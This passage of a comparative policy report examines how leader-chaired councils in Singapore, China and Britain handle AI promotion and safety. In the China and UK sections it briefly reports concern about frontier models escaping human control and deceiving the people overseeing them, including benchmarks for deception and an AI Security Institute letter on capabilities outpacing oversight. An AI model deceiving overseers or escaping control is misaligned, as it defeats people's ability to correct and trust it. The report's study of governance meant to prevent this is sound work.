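Finland's council had to ask for money every year and often received less than it recommended. Singapore's budgets last five years, and the government announces them as commitments, so ministries have less chance to reopen them. The government wanted total R&D spending, including by companies, to reach 3% of GDP by 2010 and 3.5% by 2015, but it was about 2% in 2010 and 2.2% in 2015. The council could commit public money but could not make companies spend theirs, and a council would have roughly the same difficulty getting companies to follow voluntary safety guidance.

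Wong became prime minister in May 2024, midway through the fourth plan. The plan continued, and the next one was about a third larger. This handover, the only one in the council's history, was about as easy as a handover can be. Wong had been finance minister and deputy prime minister, Lee stayed in the cabinet, and the People's Action Party has governed since 1959. The handover shows that a leader's council can keep its budget when the successor already agrees with the council.

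### Protection or exclusion?

One could defend Singapore's arrangement as a way of separating safety work from the economic missions. The safety institute is in a university, so ministers eager to launch a mission have no obvious occasion to press its researchers for particular findings. The people who write guidance on AI agents can consult at their own pace. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of separating the tasks. A council that also handled safety might have treated it as another task to speed up.

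The trouble with this defence is that the safety bodies also promote industry. The IMDA develops the industry it regulates and runs programmes to help small firms adopt AI. Teo's ministry intends to support 10,000 companies and train 100,000 workers in three years. MAS both supervises banks and builds up the financial sector, and its chairman, Gan, is the trade minister. In aviation, the first sector to start, the civil aviation authority regulates safety while working to expand the airport hub. Other countries have split these duties, most thoroughly in nuclear power. In Singapore, the conflict between safety and promotion arises inside each agency, before anyone could bring it to the council.

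The evidence therefore better supports the other reading, that the arrangement keeps safety away from the place where ministers set priorities, although this reading needs qualifying. The ministers who regulate health, transport and finance are on the council, and according to the strategy update, each sector needs its own expertise and safeguards. An aviation regulator probably knows better than a central AI body what could go wrong on a runway. But each of these ministers also has a mission to deliver. Nobody on the council has safety as a main job, and Teo is the only minister there who covers risks that belong to no sector, such as a frontier model that escapes human control.

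A single published case could change this assessment, for example if the council had delayed an aviation project until an independent tester approved it.

### The four measures

| Measure | National AI Council, from 2026 | Research council, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | No published dates | About one a year, without minutes |
| Follow-through | Aviation work begun by May; finance missions announced in November | Larger budget in every plan; targets for total spending missed |
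| Safety against promotion | No safety function; one finance mission on safe AI agents | Some money for safety research, no role in rules |
| Change of leader | Not yet tested | One handover, within the governing party |

The missing meeting dates are a serious weakness because the council's justification is that the prime minister takes part in person. There are attendance lists for Japan's ten-minute meetings and agendas for South Korea's plenaries, but even a supporter of Singapore's council could not show that Wong has chaired it more than once.

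Companies already get measurable benefits. For two years, a firm can deduct from its taxable profits 400% of the first S$50,000 it spends on AI each year, which saves it up to S$34,000 annually at the standard 17% rate. The number of companies with AI centres in Singapore, which ministers often cite, rose from more than 60 in Wong's February speech to more than 70 in the May update. On safety, the government can point to 30 tested applications, but it has not published a budget for the institute's work on frontier models or imposed binding duties on their developers.

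Teo's review could still lead to such a duty. Parliament would have to pass it, and it would outlast Wong's time in office, though the council might not.

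## China: party commissions under the top leader

Singapore's media regulator has no formal link to the AI council that the prime minister chairs. China's internet regulator, by contrast, is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which Xi Jinping founded and chaired for about nine years. The party has many such bodies, called leading groups or, if they are more powerful, commissions. Each brings ministers and party officials together under one senior leader.

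No commission deals only with AI. The two that matter most for it are the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which controls the internet, and the Central Science and Technology Commission, which steers research. Xi chairs neither today, having left both to members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven top leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, took over the cyberspace commission in the first half of 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*. Ding Xuexiang, the top-ranking vice-premier, chairs the science commission. Neither commission is now strictly a leader-chaired council, but both chairs answer to Xi.

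### Why ministries obey a leading group

*Xi's Signature Governance Innovation* (2017), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a Chinese bureaucracy in which entrenched interests often blocked or watered down new initiatives. Xi turned to leading groups to break this gridlock. Tsai and Zhou (2019), in *Integrated Fragmentation and the Role of Leading Small Groups in Chinese Politics*, counted them among Chinese leaders' most important means of getting departments to carry out their policies. Tsai (2026) updated the article under the same title for the book *Reshaping the State*.

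A leading group has a leader, member departments, a lead department and an office. The lead department drafts the papers that determine what the group discusses. The office writes the leader's speeches, gathers information and checks whether departments have carried out the group's decisions. If a department is late, the office can call it, visit it or send it a formal notice of investigation.

Ministries take this seriously because the group's leader can affect their chiefs' careers. The leader usually ranks at least one level above the department heads, and the party consults senior officials before it promotes anyone. Tsai heard in an anonymous interview about a 2009 case in which a retired group leader objected to the promotion of an official who had disobeyed instructions and often missed meetings. Other senior figures defended the official, but the promotion came a year late. Finland's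 finance ministers hardly ever attended the research council, but their absence did not carry this risk to their careers.

A leader's high rank does not always secure compliance. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Premier Wen Jiabao led the disaster relief group, but some generals in it were reportedly reluctant to follow his orders. Tsai also thinks that Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, failed to bring departments into line through the groups he headed. Tsai attributes a group's success to its leader's personal prestige. This is plausible but hard to test, because observers tend to see prestige in leaders who got their way.

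*Leading Small Groups, Agency Coordination, and Policy Making in China* (Jiang, 2023) tested whether a powerful chair can make ministries cooperate, using statistics on 26 groups formed between 2004 and 2015 under the State Council, China's cabinet. Some groups were far better than others at getting departments to make policy jointly. A leader with authority helped, and conflict between the departments caused delay. This is better evidence than the 12-country comparison could provide, since all 26 groups worked within one political system. The findings support the claim, at least in a country where the chair also influences who gets promoted.

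Tsai also lists two drawbacks: matters outside a group's remit can easily drop off the agenda, and Xi probably values loyalty above expertise when he fills the key posts. Both are serious for AI safety, which needs technical judgement and was not in any group's original remit.

### A regulator inside a commission

The cyberspace body began in early 2014 as a leading group, and Xi raised it to the rank of commission four years later. CSIS notes that the commission's office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) are one organisation with a party name and a public name. It prepares decisions for the party leadership as the commission's office, and it writes rules, inspects companies and punishes them as the CAC. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

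In China, the officials who draft the commission's decisions can also turn them into rules, which removes a step that slows most councils in other countries. Finland's council had two or three planners who could only write recommendations, and South Korea's has to rely on the science ministry to enforce the AI Basic Act. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024) describes the CAC as a "super-regulator" with potential jurisdiction over almost everything online. In 2021 the CAC investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had just listed in New York, and blocked its app. DiDi eventually withdrew from the exchange.

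The CAC has almost no independence. It controls an investment fund with small stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the social network Weibo, both of which it regulates. The stakes mainly give the state influence over the companies, so they are weak evidence of capture by industry. Political capture is the greater danger, because a regulator that acts quickly on a leader's signal can also stop acting on one. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the securities regulator's decision in 2020 to stop the payment company Ant Group from selling shares. The regulator acted at the last minute, after criticism of financial regulation by Ant's founder had alarmed central leaders.

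The CAC and other agencies have issued five main sets of AI rules:

| Subject | Issued | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deepfakes | November 2022 | January 2023 | Label content that could mislead people; verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register public services that could influence opinion |
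| Labelling | March 2025 | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks to AI-generated content |
| Human-like companions | April 2026 | July 2026 | Protect users of services that offer continuous emotional interaction; no AI partners for minors |

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final version three months later. The US Department of Commerce took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule. The CAC issued the last three sets of rules when or after Cai took over from Xi, so the change of chair did not visibly slow its work. A deputy can evidently chair the commission effectively if every ministry believes that the top leader backs him.

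Regulators moved quickly but still made concessions to industry. The draft rules on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, whereas the final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts systems that a company does not offer to the public. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, the final rules on AI companions cover fewer services than the draft. They also replace a duty to have a human take over when a user seems suicidal with a softer requirement, although they protect children more strictly.

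In 2025 the CAC's clean-up campaigns removed 14.01 million items of illegal or harmful content, took action against 590,000 accounts and groups, and closed more than 3,900 websites, according to an article about the 2026 China Internet Conference on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics. Most of this had nothing to do with AI. By June 2025, the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. These figures show that the CAC has staff and powers and uses them regularly, but they don't measure whether models are tested for dangerous abilities.

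### The science commission

The party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 to strengthen its control over research and make China less dependent on foreign technology. The commission absorbed four older leading groups. One of them was the successor to the science group that the premier used to chair, which had too few staff to coordinate much. The commission's office is in the Ministry of Science and Technology, so the ministry, like South Korea's science ministry, helps coordinate bodies it competes with for money and influence.

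The party did not name the commission's chair for more than a year. Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* that state media first described Ding as its head in June 2024. In *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, Goodrich (2024) pieced together the commission's work from provincial notices and ministry websites. According to a Beijing city government notice, it had met at least three times by January 2024, so it probably meets about once a quarter. Its standing members can do some of the work without the other members. Goodrich could name only two members with confidence, Ding and the natural resources ministry.

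The commission's decisions that became public were about money and projects. It approved a national programme for deep underground exploration and mining, and rules for central grants to local research. It also chose cities to develop as international or regional centres of innovation. Ministries report to its office twice a year on their research projects. The commission has more control over spending than most councils in other countries. Goodrich's evidence is too patchy to show whether the projects succeeded.

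Goodrich found almost no public reference to the commission in connection with AI or semiconductors, but thought it was almost certainly active on both behind closed doors. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever discussed testing a model for severe harm. The commission might raise the subject through the national committee on research ethics, which it took over in 2023, but that committee also publishes little.

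Ding himself raised safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, comparing AI to driving on a motorway, where a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. His emphasis at home has been different. In January 2026 he urged a national science conference to keep working towards self-reliance, as Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) reported.

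### Control of information or control of models

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise of AI *anquan* can mean protection from hackers, public opinion that suits the party, or human control over a dangerous model. Of these aims, the cyberspace commission has best served the party's control of information. The first duty in the generative AI rules is to uphold "core socialist values", and services need a security assessment if they could sway public opinion or mobilise people. One of the Post's sources said that most of the commission's work is spreading the party's messages online.

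In November 2025, Xi led a Politburo study session on control of the internet. In its introduction to a translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged that Xi saw AI more as a help to the party's control than as a threat to it.

China's work on severe AI harms has grown, mostly through guidance. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the CAC's direction. The second version, published a year later, covered loss of human control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also introduced a system for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in the second version a growing concern about loss of control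 and the abuse of open-source models. A third version followed in September 2026, and none of the three is legally binding on companies.

Some state bodies also test models. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But not all state researchers think these dangers are urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

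No Chinese agency has both the ability to test frontier models and the power to act on the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington too. China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several officials instead of giving it to one body that could close the gap. Cai oversees content and security, Ding oversees research and the economy, and other vice-premiers are responsible for industry and trade.

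China, unlike democracies, requires a generative AI service to pass an assessment by the CAC before it can legally open to the public. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. If the commission added tests for help with biological weapons, or for deceiving the people in charge, it would have a binding check before release without creating a new agency. The check would miss models that a laboratory uses only internally, where a loss of control may begin. The CAC's expertise is also in regulating content.

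In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called for "measures to forestall loss of control", along with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI and has reason to pick encouraging ones. Even so, Xi was more explicit than Japan's basic plan, which does not list loss of control among its risks. Two months later the CAC drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The safety framework had covered both a year earlier, so Xi's speech may have raised their priority but did not put them on the agenda.

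Legislation has moved more slowly. The State Council put an AI law on its work plan in 2023, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, but experts were still writing drafts in October 2026. Parliament did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the article commits the government to supporting AI research, computing power and data, and to better monitoring of risks. The article gives developers no new duties because it is in a chapter on what the state should do.

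The industrial targets, by contrast, are numerical. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), which sets out the "AI+" plan, aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, according to *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits Chinese officials too, although they face no competitive elections. They need to show results to whoever decides on their promotion, and adoption rates and deleted posts are easier to count than avoided catastrophes.

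### What Trump and Xi agreed

China and the United States have tried several times to reach leader-level agreements on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington. According to the Asia Society analysis, this was because the diplomats and White House staff who ran them had neither the technical knowledge nor the authority to keep them going.

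Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new dialogue between their governments. At first only Beijing announced this as a formal result, but both governments published texts after Xi's state visit to the United States in September. The governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

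An incident channel could help even rivals. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital or a power company in the other, a quick explanation might stop the victim's government from treating the break-in as an attack. But the published passages do not define an incident or name the offices that will answer the calls. China's foreign ministry usually speaks for the country on AI abroad, but it cannot give orders to the CAC, the security services or the army.

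Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on its security risks and for the technology to stay under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

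Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but its meaning is much less clear. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. Without a text, neither government could accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and Trump's successor would have nothing to confirm.

Only the two leaders could have made these agreements, and neither needed to chair an AI council to do so. Councils would matter more for carrying out the agreements, because an incident channel requires intelligence agencies, the military and regulators to share information they would rather keep to themselves. Xi's commissions have enough authority over ministries to order this, so the bigger question may be whether he wants them to.

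### The four measures

| Measure | Cyberspace commission | Science commission |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | No published schedule; Cai led one in July 2023 | Probably quarterly; at least three by January 2024 |
| Follow-through | Five sets of rules in force, with mass enforcement | Approved research projects, grants and regional centres |
| Safety against promotion | Binding rules on content; voluntary guidance on severe harm | Self-reliance first; no published decision on AI safety |
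| Change of leader | Xi handed the chair to Cai and kept control | Not tested |

China's record on follow-through is the strongest of any country so far, at least for the cyberspace commission. The commission's rules have dates, duties and an enforcer. But disagreements are kept secret, as is the science commission's membership, so there is no published case of either commission making an economic ministry accept a safety measure it had opposed. The drafts were softened, which suggests that objections to strict rules had some effect, although it is unclear whose.

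The party has had the same leader since Xi took over in 2012, two years before he founded the cyberspace body. Cai's appointment was a delegation and is weak evidence about succession. When Cai led the commission's meeting in July 2023, he read out a directive from Xi.

Food safety provides the closest thing to a test. In August 2007 the government created a leading group on product quality under Wu Yi, a vice-premier who forced provinces and ministries to cooperate. She retired in March 2008. According to Tsai, the group then practically stopped working and enforcement slackened. That September the country learned that companies had sold contaminated milk powder, which made about 300,000 infants ill. The main producer had begun to receive complaints in December 2007, while Wu was still in charge, so the link to her retirement is less direct than the timing suggests. Still, a group that cannot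 function without its chair is poorly suited to handling dangers that develop slowly.

Tsai doubts that the system of commissions Xi built across ministries will outlast him. The CAC has its own staff, powers and body of rules, so it is more likely to last than the commission above it. A successor would probably keep a regulator that controls what people read. The guidance on loss of control is not backed by law, and a successor with other priorities could let it lapse without repealing anything.

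## United Kingdom: a prime minister's council and a safety institute he sponsored

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, chaired the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet committee meant to align ministries, and sponsored a team of AI researchers that became the AI Safety Institute. The two bodies had different jobs, but both had the same prime minister's backing and dealt with the same government, so comparing them is closer than comparing bodies in different countries. The council disappeared after the next election, while the institute is now working under its third prime minister.

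### A council that changed with each prime minister

Boris Johnson set up the council in June 2021 and chaired it. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Strategic Advantage*, its purpose was to guide the use of science and technology to solve social problems, help poorer regions and raise prosperity. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, ran a new office to support it within the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. *The UK as a ‘Global Science Superpower’*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, warned early on that the new bodies might promise plenty and deliver little.

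The council had met once by 26 January 2022, as Vallance's deputy told company chairs in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Meeting of FTSE 100 Companies with Andrew McCosh* (2022). It had chosen four priorities, which UK Parliament's *Lords launch inquiry into delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022) lists as health and life sciences, the environment, the digital economy, and defence and security. Most ministries could find some of their own work in that list, so agreeing on it can't have required much of the prime minister's authority.

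The science committee of the House of Lords, parliament's unelected chamber, reported that August, when Johnson was about to leave office. It welcomed the council but told his successor to concentrate on delivery (UK Parliament, *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks science superpower becoming an empty slogan*). The peers complained that governments had been abandoning supposedly long-term strategies after a few years (quoted in Research Professional News, *Otherwise “science superpower” will remain “just an empty slogan”, warns Lords report*). They also found it unclear who was accountable and asked for a science minister in the cabinet (Times Higher Education, *UK science strategy ‘unclear and lacks focus’, peers warn*, 2022). The peers evidently did not think that having the prime minister as chair made anyone answerable for results.

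Seven weeks later Liz Truss, who had been prime minister for less than three weeks, dropped the council while cutting the number of cabinet committees from 20 to six, as Guernsey Press' *Prime Minister scraps science policy body in cabinet shake-up* (2022) reported. On 12 October her government announced a *New National Science and Technology Council* under the chancellor (finance minister), Kwasi Kwarteng. It was an inter-ministerial group, which ranks below a cabinet subcommittee, according to Times Higher Education's *Kwarteng-led UK science council downgraded to advisory body* (2022). Truss dismissed Kwarteng two days later. Sunak then took the chair himself, as Research Professional News' *Prime minister brings back top-level NSTC* reported after the government published a new list on 3 November.

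All this took less than six weeks and did not need parliament's approval. The prime minister alone decides which cabinet committees exist, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *National Science and Technology Council* (2022). The council was still on the official *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2023) in December 2023, but Keir Starmer dropped it after his Labour Party won the 2024 election. His *Cabinet Committee List* (2024) had a science and technology committee instead. By May 2026, a four-member committee on digital matters had replaced that committee, according to the *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2026).

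| Date | Body | Chair | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | National Science and Technology Council | Johnson | Social problems, poorer regions, prosperity |
| October 2022 | Council revived as an inter-ministerial group | Kwarteng, chancellor | Growth, prosperity and security |
| November 2022 | Council led by the prime minister again | Sunak | Coordination of research policy |
| October 2024 | Committee on science and technology | – | Economic growth and national security |
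| May 2026 | Digital and Technology Committee | Starmer | Digital transformation and technology |
| November 2026 | AI committee, announced | Andy Burnham | Opportunities of AI, managed safely |

Outsiders cannot find out how often Sunak's council met. When a parliamentarian asked in March 2023, the minister cited a "long-established precedent" that the government does not normally share such information (Parallel Parliament's *National Science and Technology Council* (2023) reproduces the exchange). Singapore's government has not published the dates of its AI council's meetings either, but Britain's treats the secrecy of cabinet committees as a rule.

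Some evidence suggests that the council did not align ministries well. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found more than a hundred policy papers from 13 ministries between 2021 and 2024 that referred to the role of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. Paily and Roper's *Towards a Unified Policy and Evidence Capacity* recounts that ministries also sent the funder their priorities through letters, budget announcements and ad hoc meetings, with no common framework for ranking them. The council existed for most of those years, and a prime minister, unlike a research funder, can decide which ministry's priorities come first.

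The Council for Science and Technology, an older body with a similar name, dates from 1993. Its 19 independent members advise the prime minister, who does not chair it. It has outlasted every version of the ministers' council, much as the Dutch advisory council outlasted the platform that Jan Peter Balkenende chaired.

### Money, staff and models

The AI team began in April 2023, when the government announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million) for what it soon called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June, Sunak and his technology secretary appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of AI, as its chair. Hogarth reported directly to both.

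When Hogarth arrived, the technology department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, with three years' experience. By September 2023 his team had 50 years of combined experience, and by the end of October it had 150. In May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute paid less than private companies, so money cannot be the only reason researchers joined. They probably also came because the work had the prime minister's attention and let them study models that almost nobody outside the companies could examine.

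Sunak asked Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for that access, and in June 2023 he announced that they would give the taskforce early or priority access to their models for safety research, although no law required them to. The heads of these companies wanted to attend the international AI safety summit he was preparing for November at Bletchley Park, so it would have been awkward for them to refuse him. At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money, and gave it priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers.

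The promised access took longer to lead to tests. The institute's first full reports on models it had examined before release, produced with its American counterpart, appeared in November and December 2024, about a year and a half after Sunak's announcement and months after he had left office.

Even so, the taskforce achieved far more in its first seven months than the council had in the seven months after Johnson announced it, partly because the taskforce had an easier job. Its £100 million was new money, as Finland's privatisation proceeds had been, so no ministry had to give anything up. The council could succeed only if ministers accepted each other's priorities. Sunak never had to overrule an economic minister to get his taskforce, so its success is weak evidence that he could have.

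### What Labour kept and what it dropped

Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It kept the institute, and in November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the government would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Two years later, the government has not made either change.

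Instead, in February 2025, four months before the American institute was renamed, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes. It also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

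This changed little for the control of frontier models, since the institute went on testing them. The subjects it dropped were left to other bodies. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI systems that help to profile prisoners and flag up workers for discipline, and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, also concluded that the government had focused on the benefits for growth, though it credited ministers with important steps on national security. The institute was never a regulator, so it could not have closed the gap in coordination even under its old name, but it could have supplied evidence.

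The institute has a good record on the subjects it kept. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by examining frontier models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the American government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

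Its most influential publication this year may be a letter that its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote on 29 November to Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

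Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliament's committees question the prime minister. He credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then proposed four principles for an international agreement: control, transparency, independent verification, and AI that serves the public good.

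### The ministry that promoted AI, and then disappeared

From November 2023 to July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created early in 2023. The department was also responsible for getting economic benefit from AI. Starmer had made growth his priority and said it would depend partly on AI. In January 2025 his government adopted a plan to expand computing power and set up "AI Growth Zones" for data centres.

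For a time, one person worked on both goals. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When Leung stepped back from both roles in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked Leung for both the institute and the growth zones (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). There is no sign that holding both roles softened any test, and it may have helped the institute, because Leung could report its findings directly to the prime minister. But an adviser who has to attract data centres to the country has a reason to keep on good terms with the companies that the institute examines.

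Burnham broke up the department in his first week. Its work went to other departments, with AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and responsibility for the institute going to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes experts' first reactions as divided. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

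Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, which shares a name with Sunak's but has little else in common with it. Its remit is to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity across the country", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Vallance, now a peer, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The institute and the growth taskforce are therefore both in the prime minister's office, and Narayan's department speaks for both.

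### Should a leader found a safety body and then leave it alone?

The obvious lesson of the British case is that a leader helps safety most by founding a specialist body and then leaving it in a ministry. The evidence supports the first half of that lesson well. Within about two months, Sunak's attention brought money, a chair with direct access to him and the companies' cooperation. A junior minister would have struggled to get any of these so quickly.

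The second half is doubtful. The institute stayed for less than three years in its ministry, which promoted the industry, so it is hard to say what it gained from being there. It also had other reasons to last, because it had staff with rare skills and working relations with the companies. The American institute had similar assets and survived a much more hostile change of president. The 2024 election was a mild test of the British institute's durability, since Labour had wanted to go further than Sunak.

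The leader's later involvement did no obvious harm either. Burnham read the directors' warning within a day and publicly acted on it. The November budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The weakness of the new arrangement is that it depends on a prime minister who wants to hear bad news. The letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it. A successor who found such a letter inconvenient could leave it unpublished and unanswered, and the directors, unlike Germany's research commission, would have no legal right to a public reply. A ministry would not have protected them much better, since a technology secretary with growth targets could have done the same, but the arm's-length status that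 Kyle promised in 2024 might have.

### Testers without a law

The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access has been under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill. Its testers therefore have to consider how a harsh report will affect their next request for access. Companies can also limit what the public learns. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

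Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own inquiry on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system.

Ministers have been slow to close these gaps. In September 2026 more than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The same month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government said it would explore using a cybersecurity bill, already before parliament, to cover the reporting of serious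 AI incidents and near misses. The bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also covers data centres and companies that manage IT for others, but it was not written to govern how developers train or release models. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, much as Sunak had in 2023.

Critics can plausibly argue that the institute made this delay easier, because ministers could point to it when asked what they were doing about AI. But the delay has other explanations. The government wanted growth, and press reports in early 2025 attributed the postponement of the promised bill partly to a wish to align with the Trump administration. The institute has also produced some of the best arguments for a law, including the letter that Burnham read out. He probably would not have spoken as he did without the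 institute's work.

South Korea has a statutory duty on frontier developers that its science ministry is not yet enforcing, while Britain has some of the world's most experienced testers but no such duty for them to check. A British law could be useful fairly quickly, because the people who would judge whether a developer had complied already work for the government.

### The four measures

| Measure | National Science and Technology Council, 2021–2024 | Taskforce and institute, from 2023 |
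|---|---|---|
| Meetings | One by January 2022; ministers later refused to give a number | Full-time staff, with no plenary for a leader to chair |
| Follow-through | Four broad priorities; ministries kept sending the research funder separate instructions | £100 million at the start; more than 30 technical staff within about a year; dozens of vulnerabilities found before release |
| Safety against promotion | Prosperity and research policy, with no safety purpose | Safety testing as its main job, but no binding duty on any developer |
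| Change of leader | Dropped and revived in 2022; gone after the 2024 election | Two changes of prime minister, one of them a change of party; new name, narrower remit, new home |

The institute has a strong record of follow-through on testing, but its funding is hard to check. The £500 million in the latest budget covers hospitals' cyber defences as well as frontier models, and the government's announcement gives no separate figure for the institute. Funding for Japan's safety institute is also hard to check, though the British institute at least has test results to show.

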